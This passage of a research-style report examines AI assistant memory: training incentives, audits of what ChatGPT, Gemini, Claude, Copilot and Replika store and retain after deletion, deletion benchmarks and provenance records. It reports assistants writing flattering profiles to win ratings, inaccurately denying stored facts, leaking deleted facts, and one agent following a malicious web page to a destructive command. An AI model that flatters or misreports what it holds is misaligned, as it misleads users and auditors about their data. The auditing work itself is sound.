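These methods work because researchers can write the later questions in advance. Harm is harder to include because it is rare and may come long after the training conversation ends. In Uni-Mem, a storage decision that affects none of the questions gets no feedback at all. Suppose a stored fact does harm in one of every 1,000 conversations, and training compares eight attempts at a time, as Mem-α's does. Even if all eight attempts store the fact, the chance that any of them leads to harm is

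1 − 0.999^8 ≈ 0.8%

In more than 99% of these comparisons, storing the fact would seem to cost nothing.

Another problem with waiting for real harm is that the company would have to keep a record of each decision to save an entry until the harm appeared, perhaps months later, even if the user had deleted the entry.

A better approach is to test for harm right after each training conversation. A tester could query the memory store with questions the user might ask and with questions a thief, an employer or a former partner might ask. The model's score would rise with each correct answer to the user's questions and fall with each correct answer to the others. This would teach the model that storing a secret can cause harm, without waiting for someone to steal it. The test would cover only the dangers the testers thought of, so it might still miss, for example, a note about weekend climbing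 that matters to an insurer years later.

### Flattering profiles

Users' ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but they could teach a model to write flattering profiles. Suppose an assistant can record either "has missed four deadlines this year" or "thrives under pressure". The first would help it plan the user's work, but many people would rather read the second. If the accurate entry improves 10 answers in 100, but the user notices only three of the improvements and resents the reminder five times, the flattering entry will get better ratings.

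There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. When ChatGPT became too flattering in 2025, OpenAI blamed ratings in part, but that episode concerned its answers, not what it stored. Memory-R1, by Yan and colleagues, shows more generally how a model adapts to how it is scored. When the model was rewarded for answers that another model judged to be good, its judged score rose from 57.5% to 63.6%, but its answers became longer. For example, when asked whether two people had studied together, it added an unrequested explanation instead of answering just "Yes".

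Users should still be able to delete an unflattering entry, and the assistant should respect that, but the company shouldn't treat the deletion as proof that the entry was wrong. It could ask separately whether an entry is accurate and whether the user wants to keep it. The second answer could help train the model to decide what to store. To train the model to describe people accurately, the company should check each entry against what the user said, because people can also be wrong about their own deadlines.

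## How can memory behaviour be audited?

A company can check its assistant's saved memories against what users said, but users and regulators need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. An audit should determine what an assistant stores about a person, whether that person can see it, when the assistant uses it, and whether deleting it works.

Auditors can test an assistant from outside by inventing a user. They open an account, mention facts about the invented person in ordinary chats, and look for those facts later. The facts have to be ones the assistant is very unlikely to guess, such as a rare illness rather than a liking for pizza. Donated data, such as the ChatGPT histories that Dash and colleagues collected, covers real people, but auditors can see only the memories that the company's export includes.

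Auditors can find out when an assistant uses a memory by sending the same request with and without it. Suppose an assistant suggests a loan in 30 of 100 answers when it has a memory of the user's debts, and in 10 of 100 when it doesn't. The memory then accounts for about 20 of the 30 suggestions. Answers vary, so auditors have to repeat each request, especially when they are looking for rare failures. If an assistant reveals a deleted fact in 1% of answers, an auditor who asks 20 questions has only an 18% chance of seeing it happen, and needs to ask about 300 for a 95% chance.

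Logs could settle all of this more directly, because they can record which entries the system wrote, retrieved and deleted. But normally only the company can read them.

### Five assistants and two invented people

*ForgetMeNot* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 facts in 11 categories, including diet, income, illnesses and criminal records. A program typed messages into the assistants' websites, because the developer interfaces don't include long-term memory. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, all on free accounts.

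In the ordinary chats, the facts came up while the invented user asked for help with tasks such as emails or budgets, and the user never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. They looked for each fact on the memory page, in answers to a general question ("What do you remember about me?"), and in answers to a specific question about that fact. A fact counted as stored if it appeared in any of these. The table shows the share of the 83 facts that each method found. The last column and Replika's total are calculated from averages and differences in the paper.

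| Assistant | Any method | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

ChatGPT stored 91% of the health facts. Claude stored the least overall but kept all of the financial facts, so an assistant that stores less can still keep sensitive information.

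Jarin and colleagues measured the gap between stored and visible memory by comparing the facts that specific questions revealed with those on the memory pages. On average, the questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the facts. The gap rises to about 28 points if stored memory includes every fact that any method found. Claude's page listed as many facts as the specific questions revealed, while Copilot's and Gemini's showed none.

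Some of this gap may come from deleted chats that hadn't fully disappeared. Gemini had no working option for deleting saved memories, so the researchers used the same steps to delete everything as to delete only the chats. Yet Gemini disclosed the fact in 10.3% of its answers to specific questions in the saved-memory test and in none of its answers to such questions in the deletion test, which began after a 48-hour wait. The difference may simply reflect how long deletion takes. Google has since added its Memory summary for some users, which could also narrow the gap.

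Pasted text can cause an assistant to store things the user never meant it to keep. People often paste in emails or notes that contain a phrase such as "remember this". When Jarin and colleagues pasted such text and asked for help with it, storage rose by 25 points in Copilot, 16 in Claude, 11 in Gemini and 4 in ChatGPT compared with the ordinary chats, but fell by 12 points in Replika. Claude began to store email addresses, phone numbers and legal names, none of which it had stored before. The pasted text also packed the facts closely together, so the phrases may not explain the whole increase. As with planted memories, asking the user before saving anything would help.

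The researchers also tested whether Gemini would pass memories on by email. They counted a fact as leaked if the recipient received it in an email and it hadn't come up in the current session. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. These figures don't measure how often Gemini leaks memories in everyday emails, because the researchers designed the requests to draw out memories and the account had every kind of memory turned on. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants didn't complete such tasks on their own.

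### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows how often answers to specific questions disclosed the fact. "Before" means the researchers had deleted only the chats. The average in the last column also includes less direct requests, such as tasks that required the fact. Replika's "before" figures are calculated from the paper's averages.

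| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after | Average after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

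Copilot's results are the strangest, because deletion made almost no difference after the ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after the pasted text. It seems more likely that deletion sometimes fails or runs late than that Copilot always keeps a fixed share of facts. Testing again after a month would help tell slow deletion from failed deletion.

The evidence that all five assistants leaked something is weaker for Claude. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and matched human labels on 99% of 500 examples. That is accurate enough to measure ChatGPT's leak rate of 26.7%, but grading mistakes could account for all of Claude's 0.6%. They are less likely to account for its 5.0% after the pasted text.

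Jarin and colleagues also don't report testing a control account that had never received the facts. Without one, we can't tell a leak from a lucky guess about someone's gender or relationship status. Guessing is unlikely to explain the more unusual facts that ChatGPT still disclosed, such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa.

The audit used only two invented people, so it can't show how much the results vary between users. OpenAI was also rebuilding ChatGPT's memory that June, as Dataconomy reported. Paying users in the United States received the new system first, and free accounts were due to follow within weeks, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Long-Term Personalization*, so the accounts in the audit may have changed systems partway through. Anthropic introduced its opt-in for sensitive topics in August, after the audit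 had ended. The percentages are best read as a record of that summer, and the audit would need to be repeated after every major change to stay useful.

### Comparing with an assistant that never knew

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, included the missing control. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a memory containing an invented code, both in a chat record and in a summary of it. They deleted the chat record and asked for the code. A matching copy of the system went through the same steps without ever receiving the code. The effect of having once stored it is

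Δ = R(told, then deleted) − R(never told)

where R is the share of codes that the model reproduces exactly. The result was 68% on one set of 200 invented profiles and 64% on another, and the model that had never received the codes produced none of them.

The summaries in this test copied the chat word for word, so the code was certain to survive in them. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested model-written summaries, and these often left the code out. After they deleted the original messages, about 20% of the codes were still recoverable, roughly the same as before the deletion. Rewriting, removing or redacting the summaries reduced this to zero. They ran the deletion test on only 50 cases, but both experiments suggest that deletion has to cover the summaries as well as the original messages.

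Saleh and colleagues also found that an audit can mislead when its scoring program expects answers in a particular format. Two other models scored zero when the formats didn't match, although the code appeared in 77 of one model's 104 replies and 78 of the other's. Auditors should therefore keep the full replies and check some of them by hand.

An audit can also restore a deleted fact. If the assistant reveals the fact and the system saves that answer, the fact will be available again in later sessions. In one comparison, Qwen reproduced the code in a new session in 64 of 76 cases when nothing was saved, and in all 76 when its earlier answer was saved. The effect was inconsistent in the other two models. In ChatGPT, auditors could reduce this risk by asking in a temporary chat.

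### Why an assistant's own account is weak evidence

The easiest audit is to ask an assistant what it remembers, but the model usually receives only the entries that retrieval finds, so it can't list the ones the search missed. It may also decline to repeat some that it has. In Jarin and colleagues' tests, Claude revealed 6% of the facts when asked generally what it remembered, while its memory page showed 25%. Copilot denied having a user's date of birth, then disclosed it in response to a different request. An assistant can also invent a memory, so even a confident confirmation needs to be checked against the stored text.

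A denial is especially weak evidence after a deletion. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations, along with everyday remarks that together imply each secret. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a note about dinner names the owner's spouse. The researchers deleted the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it. They then asked about the secret, both through the system's normal retrieval and by giving the model all the surviving clues.

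With one memory design, the model answered correctly 24.3% of the time through normal retrieval and 98.7% of the time with the clues. The share of recoverable secrets that the ordinary test missed was therefore

(98.7 − 24.3) / 98.7 ≈ 75%

Across five designs and four models, 85% to 99% of the secrets remained recoverable from the clues. When a model chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, 39% to 76% were still recoverable.

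Handing over the clues is a worst case, because a thief would first have to find them among thousands of messages. Deleting every clue would also remove ordinary records the user may want, but on average, removing three well-chosen messages would have been enough. An assistant could show the user those messages and ask which to delete.

Even a successful deletion may leave a trace. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed the stored data for individual exchanges from a model's working memory. The model disclosed fewer of the deleted answers than when it was only told to forget them. But a test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, because the exchange had already influenced what came after it. For most users, making the fact unrecoverable matters more than removing every trace.

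### Recording where each entry came from

To delete a fact from every summary, a system has to identify which summaries used it. That requires provenance, a record of where each entry came from, when the system made it and what it was based on. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends making this record when the system saves an entry, because otherwise a later check can examine only the entry's wording. *MemLineage* (2026) also lists the earlier entries that each new entry drew on, rates how far to trust the new entry's source, and adds a digital signature that exposes tampering.

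For an entry saying "Prefers restaurants with vegetarian options", the record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Written | 12 December 2026, by the assistant |
| Based on | "Is vegetarian" (5 December) and a chat about dinner in Lisbon |
| Type | Inferred, not stated by the user |
| Trust | Medium |
| Changes | None |

If the user deletes "is vegetarian", the system can follow the record to this entry and remove or rewrite it. Saleh and colleagues tested this by removing every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilding it from what was left. None of the codes could be recovered afterwards. But their records were complete, and a real system's records may not always show what influenced a summary. Many current designs don't do this kind of deletion. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), deletion tends to change one copy of a fact while summaries and other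 derived copies remain.

Provenance can also help trace a planted memory. *LMLineage* (2026) estimates how much the user, a web page, a tool or the model itself contributed to each sentence of an answer. In a demonstration, it traced an agent's destructive command to a fragment of text on a malicious web page. This was one example, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates usually are.

These records can also be sensitive. The note "avoids bars" is harmless on its own, but becomes sensitive when the record links it to a chat about quitting drinking. When a user deletes the chat, the system should also delete that link. To prevent the deleted fact from being saved again, Saleh and colleagues stored a scrambled fingerprint of it and blocked any new entry that matched. The stored fact is then unreadable, but the method catches only exact wording, so a paraphrase would get through.

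### How much of a person can memory reveal?

An audit that looks for known facts can miss what an assistant has worked out from a user's requests. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as MEMPROBE, tests whether someone could reconstruct a hidden description of a user from the assistant's memory alone. It simulates 50 users, each with 31 hidden details covering traits, skills, preferences and past events. An assistant helps each user with 31 tasks that could reveal these details but don't ask for them. A model then tries to reconstruct the details from what the assistant stored, and another model grades the results from 0 to 1.

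Three memory systems scored between 0.61 and 0.62 when the model could read the whole store. When it could read only the five entries the system retrieved for each detail, the scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.54. Preferences were the easiest to reconstruct, and past events were the hardest because the systems often lost the connection between an event and its consequences.

The assistants completed more than 99.8% of the tasks, even with no memory. A high success rate is therefore almost no evidence of what an assistant has stored, so auditors have to examine the memory itself.

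Ma and colleagues treat a high score as a goal for future systems, since an assistant that understands a user can help them better. But the same score measures how much a thief or a curious employee could learn from the stored memories. An audit should report the score separately for subjects the user wants remembered and those they don't. An assistant could reasonably score well on how someone likes their emails written and close to zero on their mental health, if that is what the user chose.

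### What outsiders cannot see

Outside auditors can prove that an assistant still has a fact nobody could guess if the assistant reveals it, but they can't prove that a fact is gone, because it may remain in a backup, a log or a summary that their questions didn't reach. They also can't see whether a memory influenced an ad, entered a training set or appeared on an employee's screen. Companies can also make outside audits harder. Jarin and colleagues had to leave out Grok because its bot defences blocked their program, and Mistral's assistant because of its daily message limit.

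Companies publish some tests of their own. In OpenAI's evaluations, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% after the June redesign, according to Aesop Academy (2026). This score measures how well the assistant remembers, and would be just as high if deletion never worked.

System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, could include tests of whether users can see and delete what an assistant remembers about them. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of weapons knowledge, hacking, user wellbeing and behaviour as an agent. The agent tests ran without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Such tests help evaluate the model, but a memory audit has to use the same storage, settings and delete button that users have.

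*LEDGER* (2026) turns good memory behaviour into rules that a company could check before each release. A deleted fact must never return unless the user states it again. A less trusted source must not override the user, and one person's memory must never reach another person. When the memory contains nothing relevant, the system should report that. Checking these rules can expose simple faults. In LEDGER's tests, several systems could delete a message only by its internal number, so requests that described the fact deleted nothing.

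A company shouldn't be the only judge of its own results. It could let independent auditors create test accounts, choose the facts to enter in them, and search the live store, logs and backups for those facts after deletion. The auditors could then check what people without access to those systems can't, without being given access to anyone's real conversations.

### Protecting the people whose memories auditors examine

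Auditors can use invented users for most tests of visibility and deletion, but these tests can't measure how often memories stored about real people contain health information, or how many real deletion requests fail. To answer these questions, the company could run the auditors' searches itself and return only totals, leaving out groups so small that a total could identify someone. To prevent the company from choosing flattering results, the auditors could plant test accounts among the real ones and check that the totals include them.

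Auditors sometimes have to read real memory entries, for example to judge whether an inference about someone is fair. They should ask the users for permission first, take a small sample, and read it on the company's systems so that no copies leave. Before the auditors see the entries, the company should mask other people's names and details and let users withdraw any entry they shared. It should also keep the sample out of training and delete it on a date that users know in advance.
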